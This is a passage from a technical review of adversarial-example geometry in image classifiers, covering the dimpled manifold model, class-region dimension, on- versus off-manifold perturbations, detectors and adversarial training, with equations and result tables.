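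Shamir's group predicted that the second network would be about as accurate as the first, but 43.7% is far below what ordinary networks reach on CIFAR-10. The feature account allows for this gap more easily, because the faint patterns compete with visible traits that point to the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to the feature account because Ilyas and colleagues tested the usefulness of these features only in supervised classification.

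### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran repeated the experiment with adversarial examples that he had designed to contain no useful features. He attacked one network while keeping ten others, trained on the same task from different random starts, from being fooled. In symbols, the attack minimizes

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where t is the wrong class, y the correct one, f the target network and fᵢ the ten others. He then measured how often the altered images fooled a newly trained network, and what a new network learned from them when each carried the label of the next class in the list.

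| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on them, true labels | Accuracy after training on them, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the target network almost every time but rarely fooled another network. A network trained on them learned from the visible content, so it classified most planes as cars, matching the shifted labels. It identified the true class less often than chance.

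The dimpled manifold model, as drawn with a single vertical direction, predicts otherwise. Nakkiran's examples cross the target network's boundary just as PGD's do, so cats should again have moved down and birds up, and the second boundary should again match the first. Nakkiran pictures the gradient as having an on-manifold part, which carries features, and a random off-manifold part. He designed his attack to follow only the off-manifold part. If his picture is right, a new network learns nothing from off-manifold perturbations. But the picture is only an illustration, because he didn't measure how his perturbations lie relative to the manifold.

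A defender of the model can reply that a real data manifold has thousands of normal directions. PGD may push all bird images in much the same direction, which a new network can learn to associate with the label, while Nakkiran's attack may push each image in a different direction. That would resolve the contradiction, but the defender would still have to explain why networks share some normal directions and not others.

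Engstrom and colleagues accept that Nakkiran's examples are bugs in a particular network. They say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing such bugs would not remove the ones that do. They also see the result as support for a link between transfer and learning. In their own experiments, the architectures that learned more from the mislabelled data were also easier to fool with perturbations made for another network. Nakkiran's examples fit this trend, since they do not fool other networks and a network trained on them learns nothing useful.

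### Transfer between networks

Shamir and colleagues call the transfer of adversarial examples between networks the main remaining mystery, and they hope that the common shape of the data manifold will help explain it. They argue that different networks should end up with similar boundaries near the data. A boundary that can pass over one cluster and under the next doesn't have to fit one cluster worse to fit the other better, so there should be a single best shape.

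Having boundaries similarly close to an image isn't enough for transfer, however. Suppose two networks both have a steep slope off a 26-dimensional manifold in CIFAR-10's input space, but in unrelated directions. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in the 3,046 normal dimensions is typically about 0.02, so a perturbation that just crosses the first network's boundary would move an image only about a fiftieth of the way to the second's, if both boundaries are equally close. PGD's transfer rates of 52% and 82% mean that the networks' steep directions are much more similar than random ones.

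If the manifold is flat, all its normal directions are equivalent, which leaves no reason for different networks to be vulnerable along the same one. They could share a direction if the manifold's curvature singles out certain directions, as Shamir's group hopes, or if some directions carry a little information about the class, as Ilyas and colleagues argue. The second explanation has better evidence at present because it also accounts for what networks learn from mislabelled images. It would also answer the objection from Shamir's group that the feature account doesn't explain why some features are less robust than others. If two classes differ only slightly along a direction, a short step along it is enough to make an image of one class resemble the other.

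## The view that each class region fills most of input space

The dimpled manifold model and its rivals start from the data and describe how the decision boundary runs past it, while Salvatore and colleagues start from the network. They consider all the inputs that the network would confidently classify as a cat, including images that no camera could produce, and find that these inputs spread over nearly all the dimensions of input space. They argue that such a large region must come very close to every image. On this view, vulnerability to adversarial examples depends on the dimension of the network's class regions, which training can change, rather than on the number of pixels or the dimension of the data.

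### Measuring a class region

They call the region a network's perceptual manifold for a class c, which is the set

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c, and every pixel value of x lies between 0 and 1. To draw a sample from it, they start with an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient of log p(c | x), much as PGD follows the gradient of the loss, until the probability passes 0.9. They collect up to a million samples per class and estimate their dimension in two ways.

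The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

participation ratio = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a participation ratio of 36/18 = 2, and three equal variances give 3. Points spread evenly around a circle have a ratio of 2, although a circle is one-dimensional, because the ratio counts the directions in which the whole set spreads.

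The two-nearest-neighbours estimate is a local neighbour method like the one Pope's group used, but it uses only the ratio of each sample's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, half of these ratios exceed 2^(1/d), which is 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.0014 for d = 500. Like other neighbour estimates, it underestimates d when d is large, so the large values in the table are lower bounds.

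| Network | n | Natural images of one class: participation ratio | Natural images: two neighbours | Class region: participation ratio | Class region: two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-sized inputs | 3,072 | 10–11 | 21–23 | about 2,650 | at least 412 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured | over 130,000 | not measured |
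| CLIP, full-sized inputs | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, and the region for a text is the set of images that score at least 0.6. Natural images score only about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. Samples from the regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" both looked like noise, and the estimated dimensions of the two regions were statistically indistinguishable. The estimate therefore seems to depend very little on what CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

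### The influence of the starting noise

In one sense, every network's class region has the same dimension. If a network gives an image a class probability of 0.95, it also gives more than 0.9 to every image in some small ball around it, and that ball has all n dimensions of input space. The same holds for robust networks and for people, who still see a cat in a photograph with very faint noise in every pixel. Only an effective dimension, which depends on how one draws the samples and how evenly they spread, can differ between networks.

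Starting from noise probably accounts for most of the figure of 3,060. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate law for the participation ratio of P samples with Q coordinates each:

1 / (measured ratio) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ,

where γ is the ratio for unlimited samples and coordinates. The last term is zero for pure noise. A million noise images should therefore score about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size, almost exactly what the two standard networks scored. (CLIP's full-sized figure is about 3% higher.) The variances agree as well. A uniformly random pixel value has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, and the variances of a standard network's samples cluster tightly around 0.1.

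So the samples differ very little from the starting noise. This is still important, because it means that a small change can move almost any noise image into any class. But it is a finding about distance, and the participation ratio adds little independent evidence about the region's shape.

The class regions can't all fill most of the space by volume. A network can't give two classes a probability above 0.9 on the same input, so ten such regions each cover at most a tenth of the space on average. But a region can be close to much of the space without having much volume. The isoperimetric argument about Gaussian noise in Ford's work carries over to uniform noise, with distances multiplied by at most 0.4. Even a region that contains one noise image in 10¹⁵ lies within an L2 distance of 3.2 of at least half of all noise images, while two random noise images of CIFAR-10 size are typically 22.6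 apart.

The human figure in this comparison is too low because it counts only existing photographs, not the other images people would recognize. Suppose natural images of a class spread evenly over ten directions, and we add noise that makes up half of the total variance. People can often still recognize a photograph at that noise level, and the participation ratio rises from 10 to about 40, which is still far below 3,060.

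### Slicing input space at random

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) had already measured class regions by a method that doesn't rely on the spread of samples. They took a random flat slice of d dimensions through a training image of some other class and searched it for an input that the network assigned to the target class. Two flat subspaces of dimensions a and b generally meet in n-dimensional space if a + b is at least n. So if a slice needs d* dimensions before the search reliably reaches a probability of 50% for the target class, the region has an effective dimension of about n − d*. A theorem by Gordon extends this reasoning to regions that aren't flat.

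For a CIFAR-10 network with over 90% accuracy, every class region had a measured dimension above 3,000, out of 3,072 input dimensions, meaning that a random slice of fewer than 72 dimensions was enough to reach any class. The result did not depend on the starting point, so the objection about starting noise applies much less to it.

However, the method does not measure how far away the region is. In a two-class network with a flat boundary, a random line through any image crosses the boundary somewhere, so d* is 1 and the region has an estimated dimension of 3,071, even if the crossing is far from the image. A high dimension in this sense shows that many directions lead to the class, but it does not show that the class is close in any of them.

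In 2022, Fort and colleagues also found that networks whose class regions had more dimensions were more robust to Gaussian noise and to common corruptions of the test images. Regions had more dimensions in wider networks and in networks trained on more images, and fewer when the training labels were random. Only averaging the predictions of several networks raised accuracy while lowering the dimension. The networks were trained without adversarial examples and tested on random or natural damage, so these results don't contradict a link between low dimension and robustness to attacks, but they make it hard to argue that a lower dimension is better in general.

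The two papers also report different participation ratios for natural images. For a single CIFAR-10 class, the earlier paper gives 260 and the later one gives about 10. The figure of 260 probably comes from a different calculation, because the 2022 paper also reports that 98 directions explain 90% of the variance within a class, which caps the ratio defined above at about 121. If both papers had used the same formula, the difference would matter a great deal, because the most robust networks score about 250.

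### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues model a class region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random orientation and a random centre in the cube of possible images. For a random noise image, they derive

expected squared distance ≈ (n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/6, so each of the n − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width adds 1/6 to the squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's own d dimensions, the noise image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond R counts.

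They draw the semi-axes uniformly between 6 and 30, which gives R ≈ 19.3 and roughly matches their estimate of the volume of a standard network's region. For d = 20, the second term is zero and the squared distance is 3,052/6, or about 509. For d = 3,072, the first term is zero and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11. The last figure is too low because the formula replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. The squared distance to an ellipsoid with these axes is about 50, the value Salvatore and colleagues give.

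The distance itself thus falls from about 22.6 to about 7, which is still about four times the 1.74 that an attacker can use under the standard CIFAR-10 limit.

Size also matters as much as dimension in this model. A ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions has the highest possible participation ratio, yet it lies about 21.6 from a typical noise image, hardly closer than the 20-dimensional ellipsoid. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone doesn't determine the distance. Much of their result depends on their choice of long axes, and it would take a separate argument to show that networks with high-dimensional regions must also have large ones.

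### Eighteen networks

The theory predicts that networks with lower-dimensional regions are more robust and that their regions are further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and both held. The average participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones, and the two-neighbour estimate fell from at least 500 to about 150. The squared distance from the starting noise to the sample rose from near zero to about 600. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trends, although that test covered only nine classes and used a threshold of 0.8.

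The neighbour estimates were still rising at a million samples, but the networks ranked in the same order at every sample size, so the ranking is probably right. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that even the best networks are "exponentially misaligned" with people, because the estimated dimensions of natural images are only about 10 and 24, and volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

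But the participation ratio is very sensitive to a few strong directions, such as overall brightness, so a ratio of 250 doesn't mean that the samples lie in 250 dimensions. If one direction held 6% of the variance and the other 3,071 shared the rest equally, the ratio would be about 250. Some real compression seems likely, since the neighbour estimate falls too, but the gap between 250 and 10 is a poor guide to the difference in volume.

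The samples may be the most persuasive evidence. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratios ran from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and every sample looked meaningless. For one with 60%, people could recognize some of the dogs and horses, whose regions had ratios of 307 and 289. For one with 71%, they could recognize horses, dogs and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. These were the classes with the lowest dimensions. Even so, the samples' main directions of variation matched those of natural images barely better than chance.

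The low dimension may not cause the robustness. None of these networks was trained to have low-dimensional regions, so the correlation isn't an artefact of optimizing for both, but adversarial training could easily produce both. It tends to give networks gradients that resemble the object in question. Following such a gradient from noise toward the class "dog" produces something like a dog each time, and a million pictures with similar dog shapes have a lower participation ratio than a million pictures of static. The low dimension would then be a by-product of better gradients. Training a network specifically to shrink the dimension of its class regions and then attacking it could separate the two explanations, but Salvatore and colleagues did not do this.

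The fixed confidence threshold is another problem. Robust networks typically give only 60–70% confidence to the CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, so most real photographs of dogs lie outside such a network's dog region as defined here. Standard networks often give 95% or more. The search therefore has to raise confidence well above the level of an ordinary example in a robust network but not in a standard one, and for two of the robust networks it never reached 0.9 on one of the classes. A threshold set relative to each network's usual confidence would be fairer.

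### Distances from noise and from photographs

The method itself produces part of the correlation between dimension and distance, because both numbers come from the same runs. When the search barely moves the noise, the samples keep the noise's high participation ratio, and the distance is close to zero. A squared distance of 600 exceeds the ellipsoid model's maximum of 3,072/6 = 512. Salvatore and colleagues observe that the search tends to drive pixels towards their extreme values, which probably explains the excess.

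An attacker starts from a photograph, whereas the original runs started from noise. To check whether this matters, the runs for the truck class were repeated from natural images of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter and correlated strongly with those from noise across the networks. This is good evidence that the starting point has little effect on how the networks rank.

These distances don't measure how far away the nearest decision boundary is. The search aims for 90% confidence in one chosen class and doesn't look for the shortest route, while an attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class scores highest. A squared distance of 600 is a length of about 24, 14 times the 1.74 available to an attacker, yet attacks within that limit still cut the accuracy of one of the most robust networks to 71%.

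In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence that class regions extend close to photographs. They start from a photograph of, say, a goose and move towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step they remove the part of the movement along the network's gradient, so that the confidence in "goose" hardly changes, and add a small correction to restore any loss. The final image looks like the terrier, but the network confidently labels it a goose. This worked for arbitrary pairs of ImageNet photographs, and confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the goose to the final image.

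It also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, although faint traces of the original image sometimes remained visible. The class regions of robust networks therefore aren't simply small and far from other classes' photographs. Confidence collapses just beyond each final image on the line from the starting photograph. A region could in principle approach every photograph through narrow arms along such lines while having very little volume. But Balasubramanian and colleagues also examined the triangles between a starting photograph and two of these final images. In adversarially trained networks, confidence stayed high over a significant fraction of each triangle, so at least there the region also extends between the arms.

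## Do adversarial perturbations leave the data manifold more than chance predicts?

Random perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the data manifold, because almost every direction in image space is. To show that networks favour off-manifold directions, adversarial perturbations must therefore be closer to perpendicular than random ones. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* compared the two on three datasets and found that adversarial perturbations were closer to perpendicular only on CIFAR-10.

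### The chance baseline

The on-manifold part of a random perturbation r is its projection onto the k-dimensional tangent space. As in Fawzi and colleagues' argument about random subspaces, this part makes up a share k/n of the squared length on average, so

‖r‖ / ‖r_on‖ ≈ √(n/k).

For a CIFAR-10 image and k = 128, the ratio is 4.9, so a random direction is about 12° from perpendicular. For k = 26, the ratio is 10.9, or about 5° from perpendicular. The ratio varies little between random directions, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 for k = 128.

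Shamir and colleagues give √(n/k) as an upper bound on the average ratio. It is actually a lower bound, because dividing by a fluctuating quantity raises the average, but the difference is small. For MNIST with k = 16, the true average is 7.3 and the formula gives 7.

### The measured ratios

Shamir's group approximated the manifold by training autoencoders, networks that compress an image to k numbers and then reconstruct it. A small change to any one of the k numbers shifts the reconstruction in some direction, and the group treated the k resulting directions as the tangent space. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder covered only planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only goldfish and white sharks.

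They ran an L2 version of PGD on correctly classified test images and compared the length of each perturbation with the length of its on-manifold part. They also fed the network the on-manifold part alone, to see how much it contributed to the change in the score difference (the wrong class's score minus the original class's). In a separate experiment, they projected every step of the attack onto either the tangent space or its orthogonal complement, and recorded how large a perturbation the attack needed.

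Their paper gives a chance value only for the ratio of lengths, but we can calculate the others. If the boundary is flat and randomly oriented, an attack confined to the manifold must be √(n/k) times as long as the shortest unrestricted attack, and one confined to off-manifold directions must be √(n/(n − k)) times as long. If the gradient is constant and points in a random direction, the on-manifold part of the perturbation accounts for k/n of the change in score. The table gives the measured values, with chance values in brackets.

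| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension n | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Autoencoder dimension k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Perturbation length ÷ length of on-manifold part | 3.68 (7.0) | 5.59 (4.9) | 5.5 (6.5) |
| Length of on-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted attack | 364% (700%) | 623% (490%) | 570% (648%) |
| Length of off-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted attack | 103% (101%) | 101% (102%) | 102% (101%) |
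| Share of score change from on-manifold part | 8% (2.0%) | 4% (4.2%) | 2% (2.4%) |

The perturbations were all within 16° of perpendicular to the manifold, but on MNIST and ImageNet they leaned towards it more than random directions do. Their average squared length per on-manifold dimension was 3.8 times that per off-manifold dimension on MNIST, 1.4 times on ImageNet and 0.76 times on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet ratio is too far from 1 to be due to chance, because the ratio for random directions at k = 3,584 has a standard deviation of less than 0.1. To explain the MNIST result, Shamir and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier already does well on the digits, and in their artificial linear example the perturbations stayed on the manifold.

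They also take the small on-manifold share of the score change as a sign that networks mainly use off-manifold directions, but any subspace with so few dimensions should account for only a small share. The share is about what chance predicts on CIFAR-10 (4%) and ImageNet (2%), and four times the chance level on MNIST (8%).

The rows of the table are also less independent than they look. Near a flat boundary, the shortest perturbation is parallel to the normal, so the ratio of lengths determines the other rows. Ratios of 3.68, 5.59 and 5.5 imply that on-manifold attacks need 368%, 559% and 550% of the unrestricted length, close to the measured 364%, 623% and 570%. They also imply on-manifold shares of the score change of 7.4%, 3.2% and 3.3%. So the restricted attacks mostly confirm that the networks are roughly linear over that distance and add little evidence about the manifold.

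The 623% for CIFAR-10 is a rough figure. The paper lists step sizes of 0.12 for the unrestricted attack and 1.2 for the on-manifold attack, and their successful perturbations had average lengths of about 0.30 and 1.87. Each attack therefore took only two or three steps and could overshoot the boundary by a large part of the perturbation's length.

The pictures give more support to the idea that on-manifold and off-manifold directions differ. In a perturbation that turned an 8 into a 2, the on-manifold part darkened the strokes that close the loops of the 8. In another example, it turned the grass around a plane blue, which seems to fit a change from plane to ship. Any combination of the autoencoder's tangent directions will look somewhat like a picture, but that alone wouldn't make the change suit the target class. These examples suggest that the on-manifold part of the gradient carries visible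 class information, even if its share of the gradient's length is close to what chance predicts.

### Attacks in random subspaces

Experiments on random subspaces support the chance values for restricted attacks. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran PGD inside subspaces that they drew afresh for every image, on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some subspaces consisted of randomly chosen pixel values and others of random perpendicular directions. If the attacker has m dimensions and a limit of ε in the Lp norm, the success rate depended almost entirely on the single quantity

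ε · (m/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For the L2 norm, q is 2 and the quantity is ε√(m/n), which agrees with the rule Fawzi and colleagues derived for semi-random noise. For the L-infinity norm, q is 1 and the quantity is εm/n. To get the same success rate, an attacker who can change only a tenth of the pixel values must therefore make the whole perturbation 3.2 times as long in the L2 norm, or change each of those values ten times as much in the L-infinity norm.

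Godfrey and colleagues derive the law from a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b. If the attacker can change only the pixel values in a set S, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has a length of

|f(x)| / ( Σ |wᵢ|^q )^(1/q), summing over the i in S.

A random set of m pixel values contains on average m/n of the full sum, and taking the q-th root gives the law. The law holds less well for the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The best L1 attack on a linear classifier changes only the available pixel value with the largest weight, so the average over the others doesn't matter.

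Attack success fell considerably only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the dimensions. The autoencoders' tangent spaces have between 2% and 4%, so attacks inside them should be hard even if the network treats the manifold like any other subspace. A fair test of whether the manifold is special would compare these attacks with attacks in random subspaces of the same dimension.

The law also bears on why adversarial examples exist. Godfrey and colleagues read it as support for the view that networks behave linearly near an image. Applied to subspaces, the theory of Shafahi and colleagues instead predicts that the success rate doesn't depend on m for the L2 and L-infinity norms. Godfrey and colleagues don't call this mismatch a contradiction, because the theory consists of a series of inequalities, and slightly different inequalities might lead to a different prediction.

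### How far the autoencoder is from the images

These measurements use tangent spaces at the autoencoder's reconstructions, which can be far from the images. Shamir and colleagues report that the average L2 distance between an image and its reconstruction is 2.1 on MNIST (about twice the length of the perturbation), 7.88 on CIFAR-10 (about 26 times) and 38.8 on ImageNet (about 260 times). They approximate the manifold near the image by the manifold near the reconstruction, which is reasonable only if the manifold's direction hardly changes over that distance.

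Their figures for the reconstruction error aren't quite consistent. They also give a mean squared error of 0.0001 for CIFAR-10, which would put the reconstruction only about 0.55 from the image if the mean is over pixel values. Even that distance is nearly twice the length of the perturbation.

Errors in the estimated tangent space can bias the measured ratio in two ways. First, random errors pull it towards chance, because a subspace unrelated to the true tangent space would give every perturbation a ratio of about √(n/k). The true preference for on-manifold or off-manifold directions could therefore be stronger than the table shows. Second, autoencoders tend to lose fine texture, so a perturbation made of fine texture will count as off-manifold even if natural images vary in the same way, which raises the ratio.

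Another problem is that the researcher chooses k when designing the autoencoder. The ImageNet autoencoder has 3,584 dimensions, while nearest-neighbour estimates of the whole dataset's dimension are between 26 and 43. 3,584 is also larger than the number of training photographs of goldfish and white sharks in ImageNet, which is roughly 2,600. Many of the autoencoder's "tangent" directions are probably not directions in which natural images vary.

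Diffusion models could give better tangent spaces. Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, use the score, the direction in which such a model removes noise, and compute the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the image. The score changes very little along the manifold and a lot off it, so directions along the manifold correspond to small singular values of this matrix and directions off it to large ones. For real images the small values are not exactly zero, but there is a gap between the two groups, so k can be chosen from the data with some judgement. *GeoEdit* (2026) instead generates a cloud of images from slightly different noise inputs and takes the cloud's main directions as the tangent space, with a bound on the error.

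Saito and Matsubara apply their method to blending images and to guiding image generators, and *GeoEdit* is about image editing. Nobody seems to have used either method to repeat the comparison between adversarial perturbations and chance. It would be well worth doing, because either method would remove most of the distance between the image and the point where one measures the tangent space.

### Likelihood and local dimension

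Some researchers have avoided tangent spaces by estimating how probable an altered image is. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones and so assigns each image a probability. They altered pixel values in CIFAR-10 images by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, then ranked each altered image's probability against those of the training images. Adversarial images ranked systematically low.

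But so did images with random changes within the same limit. The network still classified 87% of those correctly, while a PGD-style attack reduced its accuracy to zero. The method detected random noise and large-step attacks especially well, but was less good at detecting DeepFool's smaller perturbations. The probability therefore depends largely on how big a perturbation is, whether or not it fools the network. Song and colleagues point out the result for random noise and attribute the network's tolerance of it to a bias that many networks share.

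Newer evidence of this kind has the same weakness. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that the norm of a diffusion model's score increases with the strength of the adversarial perturbation, and interprets this as distance from regions of high probability. Random noise should also increase the norm, because the model learned to remove such noise. Saito and Matsubara object more generally that density shows where images concentrate but not how the manifold is oriented.

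Song's group also built a defence that moves each image to a more probable one nearby before classifying it. They reported that an ordinary network with this defence had 46% accuracy under attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the network and the defence together and reduced its accuracy to 9%.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used random noise of the same size as a control from the start. They estimated the dimension of the data around a point from its distances r₁, …, r_m to the m nearest ordinary images:

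local dimension = −1 / [ (1/m) Σ log(rᵢ / r_m) ].

Two neighbours at distances 1 and 2 give a dimension of 2.9, and two at distances 1.9 and 2 give 39. Adversarial examples were expected to have higher values because a point just off the manifold should have neighbours from several different parts of the data.

In the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network, adversarial examples had a clearly higher local dimension than ordinary images, while noisy images looked like ordinary ones. For the strongest attack, a detector that used the values from every layer ranked adversarial examples above the others almost 99% of the time. The difference appeared only in the layers near the output, not in the pixels or any of the convolutional layers. Since the data manifold is a surface in pixel space, the result reflects the network's internal processing and gives no evidence that adversarial perturbations leave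 the manifold more than noise does.

The high values near the output have a simple alternative explanation. An adversarial example that has only just crossed the boundary lies between two classes in the last layers, so its neighbours come from both. If so, pushing it deeper into the wrong class should lower its local dimension. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) required the wrong class to win by a larger margin. The detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% at a margin of zero to 43% at a margin of 20, even though they had trained the detector on the same attack at the same margin.

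The explanation doesn't account for all the results. With one version of an attack that also limits the L1 norm, the detector caught 43% of the adversarial examples at a margin of 0 and 60% at a margin of 10. Training on a mixture of margins didn't help either, and the detection rate was at most 45% for every attack. On MNIST, examples made for a different network fooled the target about 98% of the time in the strongest case, and the detector caught 31% of them.

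Ma's group attacked the detector with perturbations designed to keep the local dimension low, and the attack failed at least 95.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues note that Athalye's group later evaded the same detector just by using examples that the classifier put in the wrong class with high confidence.

### Gradients after adversarial training

A network's outputs on the data manifold put almost no limit on its gradient in directions that leave the manifold. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a theorem that Anders and colleagues proved in 2020: a function can be zero everywhere on a manifold and have almost any gradient perpendicular to it. Adding such a function to a classifier changes none of its outputs on natural images but can completely change how easy it is to attack. In trained networks, the architecture and training method restrict the off-manifold gradient, so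 whether it is larger or smaller than chance predicts depends on training.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, show that measuring a network's response to noise answers it. For small random noise, the average squared change in the output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Therefore

(squared change from off-manifold part of noise) / (squared change from all of it) = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²,

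with averages over the noise on the left. A network whose gradient lies along the manifold is insensitive to off-manifold noise, and vice versa.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and approximated the manifold with a 128-dimensional autoencoder. They then changed images in random directions, either along the manifold or off it, by the same length each time, so a network with a randomly oriented gradient would respond equally to both. Ordinary networks responded more strongly to the off-manifold changes, which agrees with the ratio of 5.59 against 4.9 in the table. The two results are fairly good evidence that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks slightly favour off-manifold directions, although both depend on an autoencoder.

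As Srinivas and colleagues strengthened adversarial training, the network's off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while its on-manifold sensitivity hardly changed, until the network went from being more sensitive to off-manifold changes to being more sensitive to on-manifold ones. Beyond a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. Penalizing the gradient's length and training on noisy images produced the same pattern.

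They explain it by splitting a gradient penalty into two parts:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖².

Reducing the on-manifold part conflicts with classifying the data, since the output has to change somewhere between a cat and a dog. Reducing the off-manifold part doesn't hurt classification of the training images, so robust training reduces that part first. This argument is plausible, but Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous theory of why robust training has this effect.

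Despite the reversal, the gradients of robust networks can still lie mostly off the manifold. If a network were equally sensitive to every direction, 95.8% of its squared gradient norm would be off the manifold, because 2,944 of the 3,072 directions are. For half of it to lie on the manifold, the network would have to respond about 4.8 times as strongly to a random on-manifold change as to a random off-manifold change of the same length.

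Srinivas and colleagues also argue that the best possible classifier would have gradients along the manifold. This classifier's gradient is a weighted difference between class scores, and their proof assumes that each score is tangent to the manifold. Stanczuk and colleagues found the opposite for diffusion models, whose scores point straight at the manifold when the image is close to it. The perpendicular parts of the scores cancel if all classes share one manifold, but they need not cancel if each class has its own, so a good classifier may then need some off-manifold gradient.

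One of their experiments did not require approximating the manifold. They placed the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit, so they knew exactly which pixels were irrelevant to the label, and added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one.

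## Are on-manifold adversarial examples ordinary generalization errors?

Ordinary attacks leave the data manifold because nearly every direction does, but an attacker can also search only among inputs that lie on it. Any error found there is an error on an input that could have appeared in a test set. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, concluded that such errors are failures of generalization, meaning performance on new inputs from the same source as the training data. They defended four claims:

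1. Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold.
2. On-manifold adversarial examples exist too.
3. Robustness to on-manifold examples is essentially generalization.
4. Robustness to ordinary attacks and generalization don't necessarily conflict.

### Attacks inside a generative model

Under their definition, an on-manifold adversarial example for an image with label y is an altered image x̃ that the network misclassifies although y is still the most probable true label:

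p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′.

This condition is needed because a 5 can gradually turn into a real 6 without leaving the manifold, and a network that then classifies the image as a 6 is right.

To find such examples, they use a generative model. An encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers z, called its latent code, and a decoder turns codes back into images. The attacker runs PGD on the code instead of the pixels:

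maximize L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ) subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η.

The manifold of FONTS, an artificial dataset, is known exactly because a program generates the images. The program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates them. It serves as the decoder, and six numbers control the transformation. For EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, and for Fashion-MNIST, one VAE-GAN per class approximates the manifold. A VAE-GAN is an autoencoder that also learns to fool a second network trained to spot generated images. Using a separate model for each class is meant to preserve the label, but a generator of 5s might still draw something closer to a 6.

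The evidence for the first claim is weak. When they projected PGD examples from FONTS back onto the manifold, they almost always recovered the original image. Random noise would give the same result, since on average less than 1% of its squared length lies along the manifold's six directions out of 784. They also argue that if the loss is constant along the manifold near an image, its gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. But if the loss is constant and low there, the image has no on-manifold adversarial examples nearby, so the argument can't apply to the images the second claim is about.

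For the other two claims, they trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and plotted each attack's success rate against test error. On FONTS and EMNIST, the success rate of on-manifold attacks closely tracked test error as it fell. The relationship was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which they attribute to the quality of the generator. The success rate of ordinary PGD hardly changed as test error fell, except for adversarially trained networks.

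These plots show that more data reduces both test error and on-manifold vulnerability, but that could happen even if the two were different problems. The line for ordinary attacks is flat partly because of a ceiling effect. For fully connected networks, PGD succeeded almost 100% of the time at every test error, so the rate could hardly rise. A check on photographs of faces is more convincing because the average perturbation size led to the same conclusion there.

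### From an average error to a worst case

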